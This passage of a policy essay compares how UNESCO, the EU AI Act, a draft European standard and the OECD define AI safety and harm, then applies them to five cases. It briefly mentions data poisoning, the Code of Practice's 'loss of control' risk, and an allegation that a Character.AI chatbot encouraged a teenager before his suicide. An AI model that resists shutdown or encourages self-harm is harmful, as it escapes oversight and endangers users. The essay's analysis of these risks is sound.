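"Absolute" seems to allow for some remaining risk. The advisers want a proportionate approach in which lower-risk uses of AI can advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing and human oversight. Guide 51's definition of risk does not treat reversibility as a separate factor. Adding it could indirectly bring some social effects into safety decisions. Suppose a city hands its benefits office over to an AI system and the experienced staff leave. If the system starts to fail after working well for years, the city no longer has anyone who can do the job. The advisers' concern about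 societies' growing dependence on AI would be a reason to test that system more thoroughly before the staff leave, even if the chance of injury is small.

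## Unwanted harm to people and ecosystems in the UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a text that the organisation calls the first worldwide standard for AI ethics. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and the second principle is "Safety and security". Like the European guidelines, the Recommendation covers political and cultural harm mostly under other headings, but its wording makes it easier to treat such harm as a safety problem.

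### Two sentences on safety

The two-sentence principle defines safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". A hospital program that overlooks tumours because its training data included few older patients poses a safety risk, while one that an outsider could tamper with poses a security risk. UNESCO expects better access to good data, with privacy protected, to make AI safer by helping developers train and validate their models better.

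UNESCO doesn't define "harm", and it is unclear who has to find a harm unwanted. The women who lose interviews because of the hiring tool don't want that result, but the company may not mind it. "Unwanted" could also exclude harm that everyone involved accepts, such as a surgeon's incision. UNESCO also equates harms with risks, which blurs a distinction that matters in Guide 51.

The principle protects people, the environment and ecosystems. Unlike Guide 51, it does not mention property. It applies throughout a system's life cycle, which for UNESCO runs from research and design through trade, financing and use to disassembly. It would therefore cover a worker who breathes in toxic dust while dismantling old servers, even though no AI system is running by then.

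UNESCO says unwanted harms should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated". Taken literally, this allows no remaining risk, and ISO and IEC consider that a misunderstanding of safety. UNESCO is less strict elsewhere. It accepts that principles can conflict and have to be weighed case by case, and it bases trust in AI partly on "adequate measures" to mitigate risks. It also calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety". That leaves the threshold to bodies like ISO and IEC, which give no figure in Guide 51 either.

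The first sentence is also passive, so it does not specify who must eliminate the harm. The fairness principle is clearer because it assigns duties to member states and to "AI actors", meaning anyone involved in at least one stage of the life cycle.

### Where political and cultural harm appears

The first of UNESCO's four values, respect for human rights and dignity, has the broadest list of harms. Under this value, no person or community should be "harmed or subordinated, whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally". The list is about as broad as the European expert group's principle of prevention of harm, though UNESCO puts it in the main text and the expert group put its own in footnotes.

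The other values are a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The last value covers some political harm, because under it AI should not turn individuals and groups against each other. A recommendation system that shows people the content that makes them angriest at their neighbours could violate this value even if it works as its designers intended.

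The first principle, "Proportionality and Do No Harm", turns some of these concerns into procedures. It calls for a risk assessment and preventive measures if an AI system could harm people, human rights, communities, society at large or the environment. Whoever chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on sound science. A person should make the final decision if the effects are hard to reverse or a life is at stake. The principle also rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (usually, rating people by their behaviour), both of which could do great political damage without injuring anybody.

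The policy area on culture almost directly addresses the voice assistant example from the previous section. UNESCO encourages states to examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect human language, including any decline in use that could cause endangered languages and local dialects to disappear. It also wants states to use AI to preserve such languages and to ensure that recommendation algorithms help people find local content. The words "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the seven paragraphs on culture, which refer to "cultural impact" and "negative implications", much as ISO and IEC refer to the "impact" of AI on society.

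### Whether such harm is a safety risk

Under the UNESCO Recommendation, a voice assistant that drives a language out of use is arguably a safety risk, provided that somebody wants the language to survive. The Recommendation equates safety risks with unwanted harms, and it counts political and cultural harm as harm when it sets out its values. This reading assumes that "harm" keeps the same meaning throughout the text. The European guidelines do not equate safety risks with harms in a comparable way.

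Other passages suggest a narrower reading of safety. The stated purpose of the safety principle is "human, environmental and ecosystem safety and security". This leaves out communities and society at large, which the preceding principle includes. UNESCO also tends to distinguish safety from rights and fairness when it mentions them together. For example, people should know when an AI-based decision affects "their safety or human rights", and developers may have to disclose assurances "such as safety or fairness measures".

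The UNESCO Recommendation comes closest to a social concept of safety under the value of peaceful societies, where AI should not undermine "the safety of human beings and communities". But the safety of communities could still mean physical safety, as when a faulty flood warning system fails to alert a village. The Recommendation lists turning groups against each other separately in the same sentence, which suggests that UNESCO did not regard social division as simply a lack of safety.

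UNESCO never expressly calls political or cultural harm a matter of safety, although its wording permits that interpretation. The interpretation matters in practice because AI actors should make "all reasonable efforts" to minimise and avoid discriminatory outcomes under the fairness principle, but unwanted harms have to be eliminated under the safety principle. If safety covered discrimination, a company that had made a serious but only partly successful effort to correct its hiring tool might satisfy the fairness principle but would fail the safety principle. It seems unlikely that the member states wanted two different standards for the same harm, which is another reason to prefer the narrower reading of safety.

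### From expert draft to adopted text

In March 2020, UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all of its regions. They wrote a first draft in about six weeks, and a public consultation that summer produced more than 50,000 comments. The revised draft went to the member states in September, and 48 of them sent written comments. UNESCO's staff worked these comments into a new text, the *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021), which member states received in March 2021.

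Governments then negotiated the wording. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes two formal sessions, in April and June, with about 300 participants from 102 member states and a number of observers. The first session covered so little of the text that delegates held another 12 days of informal talks to go through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They approved the result in June, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted it on 23 November.

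The table compares three successive versions of the text: the experts' first version, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020); their revision, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020); and the text that the negotiators approved, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). The safety principle did not change between June 2021 and the Recommendation's adoption.

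| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risks | "Unintended harms" | "Unwanted harms" | "Unwanted harms" |
| What to do about them | Avoid them | Avoid them | Avoid, address, prevent and eliminate them |
| What the safety principle protects | Not specified | People, the environment and ecosystems | People, the environment and ecosystems |
| Kinds of harm to people listed outside the safety principle | Physical and mental | Physical, mental, economic, social and political | The same, plus cultural harm, and harm to communities |
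| Harms that call for a risk assessment under the proportionality principle | No such provision | Harm to people, the environment and ecosystems | The same, plus harm to human rights, communities and society |

The change from "unintended" to "unwanted" may have been only a matter of style, but it affects what counts as a safety risk. The new word avoids Raji and Dobbe's objection to relying on the designer's intent, because applicants don't want to be harmed by a hiring tool even if the company knows about the harm and keeps the tool.

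The experts also dropped a reference to catastrophe. In May 2020, their safety principle called for research on the risks of "long-term AI" to avoid "catastrophic harms". The adopted text still asks states and businesses to support research on potential safety risks, but that passage no longer mentions catastrophe.

Revisions between September 2020 and June 2021 made the threshold in the safety principle stricter but didn't change the list of what it protects. Revisions in the same period added communities to the passages on human dignity and proportionality, and cultural harm to one of them. If UNESCO or its members had wanted safety to include social harm, they could have added communities to the safety principle too. The omission is only modest evidence for the narrower reading, because the people who revised one paragraph may not have been thinking about the other.

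### What negotiation did to the wording

The additions to the passage on dignity, including cultural harm, most likely came from states' written comments rather than from the negotiators. In April 2021, the negotiators disagreed about how the passage dealt with harm to individuals and communities, and left it in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed on. In June they approved it "as in its original form", which presumably means the March draft. They also withdrew their amendments to the passage on risk assessment. The rapporteur recorded no dispute over the safety principle, so it is unclear who added "addressed, prevented and eliminated".

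The negotiators changed other passages more visibly, sometimes reaching agreement by deleting a word. The experts had described AI systems as "technological systems", and some delegates wondered whether they were really "socio-technological". The adopted text calls them just "systems". This definition therefore leaves unclear whether safety concerns only the software or also the people who work with it.

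In another case, delegates kept two references that were in tension with each other. Iran and Russia wanted to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia also wanted to remove a reference to local customs and religious traditions. Both stayed because most delegates thought the original text was a good compromise. Russia had more success with the words "on a voluntary basis", which now describe how states apply the whole Recommendation. Later in the talks, delegates cited those words as a reason not to weaken the passage on businesses any further.

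Delegates also tried to avoid long lists, which might leave something out or become outdated. This could help explain why the safety principle doesn't list harms, but only partly, because delegates accepted a list of six kinds of harm under human dignity.

GPD (2021), an organisation that followed the negotiations and had criticised earlier drafts, found that the final text gave human rights a more central place. Still, a concept that a hundred governments have to accept is likely to stay general. Almost any government can agree to eliminate unwanted harm if it keeps its own view of which harms are unwanted.

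### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The Readiness Assessment Methodology is one of two tools that UNESCO promised in the Recommendation to develop. It examines a country rather than an AI system, and helps the government find out whether its laws, policies and institutions can deal with the risks of AI. An assessment might show, for example, that no authority has the power to inspect hiring software.

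The second tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is a questionnaire about a particular system. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI, though developers can use it too. Officials first describe the system, consider whether they need AI, check that the system is not for social scoring or mass surveillance, and plan how to consult the people it will affect. They then work through UNESCO's principles. They should start before buying the system and review their answers periodically once it is in use.

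Suppose a regional health service wants a chatbot that answers questions about medicines in a minority language. Under "Safety and Security", officials have to answer questions such as these:

- How have the developers protected the chatbot from manipulation?
- How have they protected its training data from poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data to change how the model behaves?
- If someone did corrupt the data or manipulate the chatbot, how would anyone know?
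- Did the developers test the chatbot before use, and how robust was it?
- How often will they test it again?

Most of these are about security. Answering the questions on testing could reveal that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses, but none of them directly concerns injury to a patient when nobody has attacked the system. An engineer applying Guide 51 would start with the possibility of such an injury. Officials can still add it to a table for other effects on safety. UNESCO's example of a negative effect in that table is having no way to detect data poisoning.

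Many of the chatbot's other possible problems come up in different parts of the questionnaire:

| Problem | Where officials would most likely find it |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants false advice about medicines in the training data. | Safety and security |
| The chatbot misunderstands speakers of one dialect. | Fairness, non-discrimination and diversity |
| It insults patients or spreads false information. | Fairness, non-discrimination and diversity |
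| It stores patients' questions for longer than necessary. | Privacy and data protection |
| The health service dismisses its bilingual staff, and nobody left can check the answers. | Human oversight and determination |
| Young people copy the chatbot's standardised phrases, and a dialect dies out. | No direct question |

In the third row, UNESCO's questionnaire puts abusive language from a chatbot, and the damage it may do to users' psychological well-being, under fairness. Guide 51, the engineering standard, gives safety a broader role here, because it would treat a resulting depressive illness as damage to health and therefore as a safety matter.

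The last row shows how the questionnaire can miss a cultural harm that the Recommendation covers. The questionnaire's section on sustainability mentions the "human, social, cultural, economic and environmental" effects of AI, but its questions are only about the environment, such as how much power the system uses and what happens to old hardware. Officials might still learn about the threat to the dialect by consulting its speakers. If they did, the questionnaire would give them a good way to record it, because they rate each negative effect's gravity, its likelihood and how far someone could remedy it, and choose a timescale as long as "intergenerational". They could record, for example, that the dialect's death was unlikely but almost impossible to reverse.

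UNESCO sets no pass mark. Officials themselves describe the extreme cases in which they would stop the system immediately, so two health services could buy the same chatbot and set very different limits for stopping it.

The questionnaire is limited evidence of what the member states meant by safety in 2021, because it was written two years later and expresses its authors' views, not necessarily UNESCO's. The foreword gives slight support to the opposite reading. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, complains there that companies released generative AI without full assurances of "safety and trustworthiness", and mentions racist and biased results in the next sentence. She may have thought of bias as a safety problem, or only as a reason not to trust the products.

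### Use of the tools by 2026

States do not have to use either tool. During the negotiations, Russia wanted both to be available only "upon request" and considered so much emphasis on evaluation premature. Other states replied that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States", a phrase delegates had already added to the text.

By 2026, UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a university laboratory in Chile, had piloted the Ethical Impact Assessment with public and private institutions across Latin America, according to Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*. Such pilots can show whether officials can answer the assessment's questions. To find out whether the answers prevent harm, someone would have to follow the systems after purchase and compare them with similar systems that had not been assessed.

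## Safety and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act and the OECD's definition of an incident

A law that imposes duties and fines has to specify which harms trigger them, whereas a guideline can leave "harm" undefined. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding AI Act with the guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers a good deal of social harm, mostly under the heading of fundamental rights.

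The AI Act's first recital, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), calls for a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and counts democracy among the fundamental rights. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, also lists the rule of law and environmental protection among them. Democracy is a form of government rather than a right, so the drafters seem to have used "fundamental rights" to cover social harm in general. They would not have needed to do so if "safety" already covered such harm.

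Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties. Recital 27 of the AI Act restates the 2019 expert group's seven requirements as principles. It summarises "technical robustness and safety" as coping with problems, resisting attacks and minimising unintended harm. Discrimination comes under a second principle, and long-term effects on society and democracy come under a third. The recital keeps the group's headings, but its summary is too short to show how the drafters understood each word.

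Recital 5 describes harm much more broadly, as material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. The Act's binding text defines risk but not harm. Under the Act, as in NIST's framework, a system can therefore cause harm without being unsafe.

### Safety components

The heaviest duties in the Act, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, exam marking and border control. It can also be high-risk through what the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route. This route covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself such a product, if the product needs a third-party assessment.

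The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's original definitions, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this wording and added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

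For example, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. Software that sends the lift to the busiest floor is for convenience, so it is a safety component only if a fault in it could endanger someone, perhaps by moving the lift with its doors open. If this software works as intended but stops the lift abruptly to save time, and frail passengers fall as a result, it may not count as a safety component unless a court reads "failure" broadly, because it isn't meant to protect anyone and hasn't malfunctioned. The law on lifts would still apply to the lift. The definition is narrower here than Guide 51, which covers injuries whatever their cause.

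The definition does not include social harm, so the hiring tool is not a safety component. It is still high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its provider, the company that develops it or puts its name on it, has to manage risks, check the training data for bias and allow for human oversight. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act leaves discrimination out of "safety", but applicants lose little protection as a result.

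The same amendment uses "safety" more loosely elsewhere. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a provider did not intend such images but could foresee them, the ban applies unless the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards. The examples in the recitals include content filters and training a model to refuse requests. These measures protect people from abuse and humiliation rather than injury. AI developers commonly use "safety" in this way, and the drafters may have adopted their vocabulary. The drafters did not define "technical safety measures", and the phrase does not affect what counts as a safety component.

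### Serious incidents

A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Social harm counts here under "fundamental rights", but only if someone has broken a law. EU law bans sex discrimination in recruitment, including the use of apparently neutral criteria that disadvantage women without a good enough reason, so the hiring tool's ranking would probably count. The voice assistant that drives a minority language out of use probably would not, because companies generally have no legal duty to support such a language.

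Under the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, but a breach of fundamental rights counts whatever its severity. Taken literally, the definition covers unlawful discrimination against a single applicant but may not cover a broken finger.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a "widespread infringement", which means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A provider could therefore have less time to report a hiring tool that discriminates across Europe than a robot that kills a worker. But the deadline is easier to apply to the robot, because the hiring tool's discrimination can't be dated to a particular day, and the provider may not know about it until someone compares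 the results for men and women.

### Systemic risks and the Code of Practice

"Systemic risk" is the broadest of the Act's three terms. It applies only to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and only to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale.

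| Term in the Act | Does it include social harm? | Under which word? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component | No | None |
| Serious incident | Yes, if it involves a breach of EU law protecting rights | "Fundamental rights" |
| Systemic risk | Yes, if it is large and specific to the most capable models | "Fundamental rights" and "the society as a whole" |

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter on systemic risk is called "Safety and Security". Providers who sign up to it always have to assess four risks:

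- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large populations in ways that could undermine democracy.

The fourth, manipulation, is a social harm, so the Code places at least one social harm in a chapter with "safety" in its title. But the chapter covers every systemic risk, and the Act's definition of systemic risk lists safety as only one of the interests at stake. The title is therefore weak evidence that the Code treats manipulation as a safety problem in the strict sense.

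Providers also have to look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. The first draft, from November 2024, had large-scale discrimination on its main list, but the final version lets providers decide whether their model poses such a risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a Commission report, explains that providers must assign people to oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance on systemic risks. If a provider concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the Code does not require it to assign anyone to that risk.

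### Why the EU used product-safety law

The EU can pass a law only if its treaties give it the power, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights adds no powers. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. Rules for products that cross borders fit this power much better than a general law on rights and technology would.

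The EU also already had a system for regulating product safety. Since the 1980s, its laws on products such as toys and machines have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. Manufacturers assess whether a product meets the requirements, sometimes with an outside body, and then attach the CE mark. Many of these products were already starting to include AI.

Under the AI Act, the provider of the hiring tool identifies the tool's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then reduces them, first by changing the design, then by adding controls, and finally by informing and training users, much as Guide 51 recommends. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, document the work and assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment software can do this assessment themselves. If the provider follows a harmonised standard,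 meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers.

### The objection from rights

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this design in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They pointed out that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make many of the value judgements, that civil society groups often lack the resources to take part, and that most providers would check their own compliance. Almada and Petit argued in *The EU AI Act* (2025) that tools made for product safety are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights.

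A failure rate shows only part of the problem. The protective function in the chemical plant was allowed to fail once in 2,000 demands. Suppose an improved hiring tool rejects one woman in 2,000 because of her sex, and 200,000 women apply to the companies that use it. An engineer might consider that a good rate, but 100 women would have suffered discrimination. A court would consider each woman's case, and an employer could not defend itself by citing the 199,900 women who were not discriminated against.

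Whether an AI system violates rights also depends on circumstances that its provider can't know in advance. The police may be justified in using face recognition to find a kidnapped child but not to identify people at a peaceful protest. The software is the same in both cases, so an assessment before sale can't settle whether its use is lawful.

One reply is that lawsuits often come too late. A woman who never learns that software put her on page two cannot sue, but a duty to check for bias before sale could prevent the problem. The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to companies that use the systems but does not require them to check for bias.

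The Act also leaves discrimination law in place, so a CE mark does not make the hiring tool's ranking lawful. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights can obtain the provider's documentation. Some users of high-risk systems must assess how their use of the system affects those rights, but this duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. An ordinary private employer would usually be exempt, even though it knows far more than the provider about who gets interviews.

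These replies show that product-safety methods can help protect rights, but they do less to answer Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's complaint about who makes the value judgements. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reviews finished standards against the Act before giving them legal effect. But the European Ombudsman (2025), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's position that it was not responsible for the standards process or its outcomes. The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a civil society group's complaint about how little the standards bodies have to disclose. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

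### Rights in the draft standard on AI risk

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing the standards for the Act. In 2024 their AI committee declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Their draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, builds on product-safety methods and applies them to rights as well.

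The draft bases its definition of harm on Guide 51 but changes it in two ways. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces the draft's definitions, harm now means injury or damage to people's health "or interference with fundamental rights". Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can lead to one of these. The hiring tool therefore does harm under the draft's definition, even if it damages no one's health.

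A system can interfere with a fundamental right even if no one is worse off or notices. If the hiring tool read applicants' private messages without consent, it would interfere with their privacy even if it then ignored the messages. Under the draft, it makes no difference that the women on page two don't know software ranked them. People whose livelihood depends on a system's decisions can also count as a vulnerable group, which would include many job applicants.

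Tolerable risk is harder to adapt. CEN and CENELEC distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to limit under certain conditions. Freedom from torture is a standard example of an absolute right, and privacy of a qualified one. No level of interference with an absolute right can be acceptable, while for a qualified right the provider has to find out what the law permits before it can set a limit. The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft gives no levels. It describes consultation as a way to bring in different views, and allows groups such as charities to speak for the people affected.

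The draft even comes close to making rights part of safety. A note to the definition of harm explains that safety in product standards usually means the absence of unacceptable risk, but that here it "refers to the protection from harm" from using the AI system. Since harm includes interference with rights, protecting equal treatment would be part of safety. Yet the draft's scope refers to "health, safety and fundamental rights", which would be repetitive if safety already included rights. The committee probably copied the list from the Act and may not have noticed the overlap. Still, the note goes further towards including rights in safety than anything in Guide 51.

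The draft was not yet a standard in late 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, began in May 2026, and the German consultation ran until 11 November, according to Germany's standards body, DIN (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That would leave about eight months for the Commission's review of the text before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

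According to the European Parliament's briefing, CEN and CENELEC missed earlier deadlines in April and August 2025, and the lack of standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act was in place, on quality management. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided on a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, criticism of its definition of harm might not be addressed until the second edition.

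### Incidents and safety at the OECD

The OECD has a similar list of harms but no power to impose fines. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) aims to give countries a common vocabulary for reporting what goes wrong. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm. The definition includes use, so an incident doesn't require a malfunction.

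| What suffers | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's health | Injury or other harm | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or breach | Any breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
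| Property and the environment | Harm | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Communities | Harm | Serious harm | Not listed |

The last row matters most for social harm. If a voice assistant caused a community to lose its language, the community could report an AI incident to an authority that used the OECD's terms, even if nobody had broken a law. The OECD does not set a precise test for harm to a community, so two countries could classify such cases differently.

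The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The bias in the hiring tool would be a hazard if a tester found it before any company used the tool. This definition is broader than Guide 51's because it includes possible violations of rights and harm to communities.

Safety has a much narrower role in the OECD's AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024, the month the incident paper came out. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". This wording is circular because it explains safety in terms of safety risks. Fairness, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights belong to a separate principle on human rights and democratic values. The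 hiring tool causes an AI incident and conflicts with that principle, but does not clearly conflict with the one on safety.

The 2024 revision added one social concern, "information integrity", to the safety principle. There should now be mechanisms, where technically feasible, to strengthen it while respecting freedom of expression. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date could thus raise an issue under a heading that includes safety. But the drafters also added misinformation to the principle on human rights, so they did not treat it as only a safety problem. They may have put the mechanisms under safety because many are technical, such as labels that show whether AI made an image.

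## The definitions applied to five cases

Real cases usually involve several harms and several causes, so they are a harder test for a definition than the invented hiring tool, which does one kind of harm in one way. The five below involve a road death, discrimination by a tax office, a boy's suicide, ethnic violence and the spread of bad translations in languages with few speakers.

### An Uber test car in Tempe

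The 2018 crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss looks at first like a simple malfunction. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), makes that harder to maintain. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

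The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. The engineers had built in this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also decided that the car should brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not merely soften one. After the pause it was too late to prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

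The software recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. It misclassified a pedestrian as a vehicle, which was an error, but it discarded her track and withheld braking as its designers had specified. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The crash belongs partly in each row of the left-hand column of the grid in the first section.

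### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality, and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Eligibility for the benefit depends on lawful residence, not nationality, as the Dutch data protection authority pointed out in *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*.

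Officials penalised families on mere suspicion of fraud. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, whose debts to the tax authority pushed them into poverty. More than a thousand children went into foster care, and some victims died by suicide. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Removing the model would not have solved the whole problem. In a related case about a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, tax office staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as possible signs of fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

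### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for chatting with artificial characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her account, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage. She alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and his basketball team, and came to believe he was in love with one of the characters. She said that in his last conversation with the character, he spoke of coming home to it, and it encouraged him.

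The company denied the allegations, and no court has tested them. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits without admitting liability. The mother's case ended on 15 October 2026, when she and the estate dismissed it and gave up the right to bring it again, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records. Moen found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The company filed for bankruptcy in the same week as the dismissal. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hopes to sell the platform and will otherwise close it.

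### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet. In November 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

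Facebook ranked posts partly by how much reaction they were likely to provoke. Hateful posts can provoke a lot, so the ranking system could spread them without malfunctioning. But the army and its supporters wrote many of the posts. The UN mission did not settle how far posts had led to actual violence, and nobody can say with confidence how many people would have died without Facebook.

### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

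*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, which Pam (2025) reposted from MIT Technology Review, opens with Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia and deleted almost everything in it. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

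AI developers train models on text from the internet, and for some small languages Wikipedia is the largest source. When a model's translation mistakes end up in Wikipedia articles, the next model learns from them and may translate even worse. The evidence so far is mostly about bad articles. Damage to the languages themselves is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

### The verdicts

The table assumes that the allegations against Character.AI are true and that every system was used in the EU with the AI Act fully in force. The entry "Safety" means that the harm falls under the document's own definition of safety or its safety heading. Other entries name the heading that covers the harm most directly. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that depends on interpretation.

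| Case | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Amodei and colleagues | Ethically Aligned Design | Expert group | UNESCO | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Safety | Safety | Competence† | Safety | Safety | Safety, but mostly under vehicle law |
| Dutch benefits | Not covered, except for resulting illness or death† | Fairness† | Human rights | Non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness† | Fundamental rights |
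| Character.AI | Safety† | Safety, unless the company expected the harm† | Well-being | Safety; human agency† | Safety† | Banned practices† |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Safety, for the deaths and burnt homes† | Safety for the ranking; abuse for the propaganda† | Human rights; awareness of misuse | Societal well-being; safety for the deaths† | Peaceful societies; safety for the deaths† | Not covered |
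| Small Wikipedias | Not covered | Safety† | Well-being† | Societal well-being† | Culture | Not covered |

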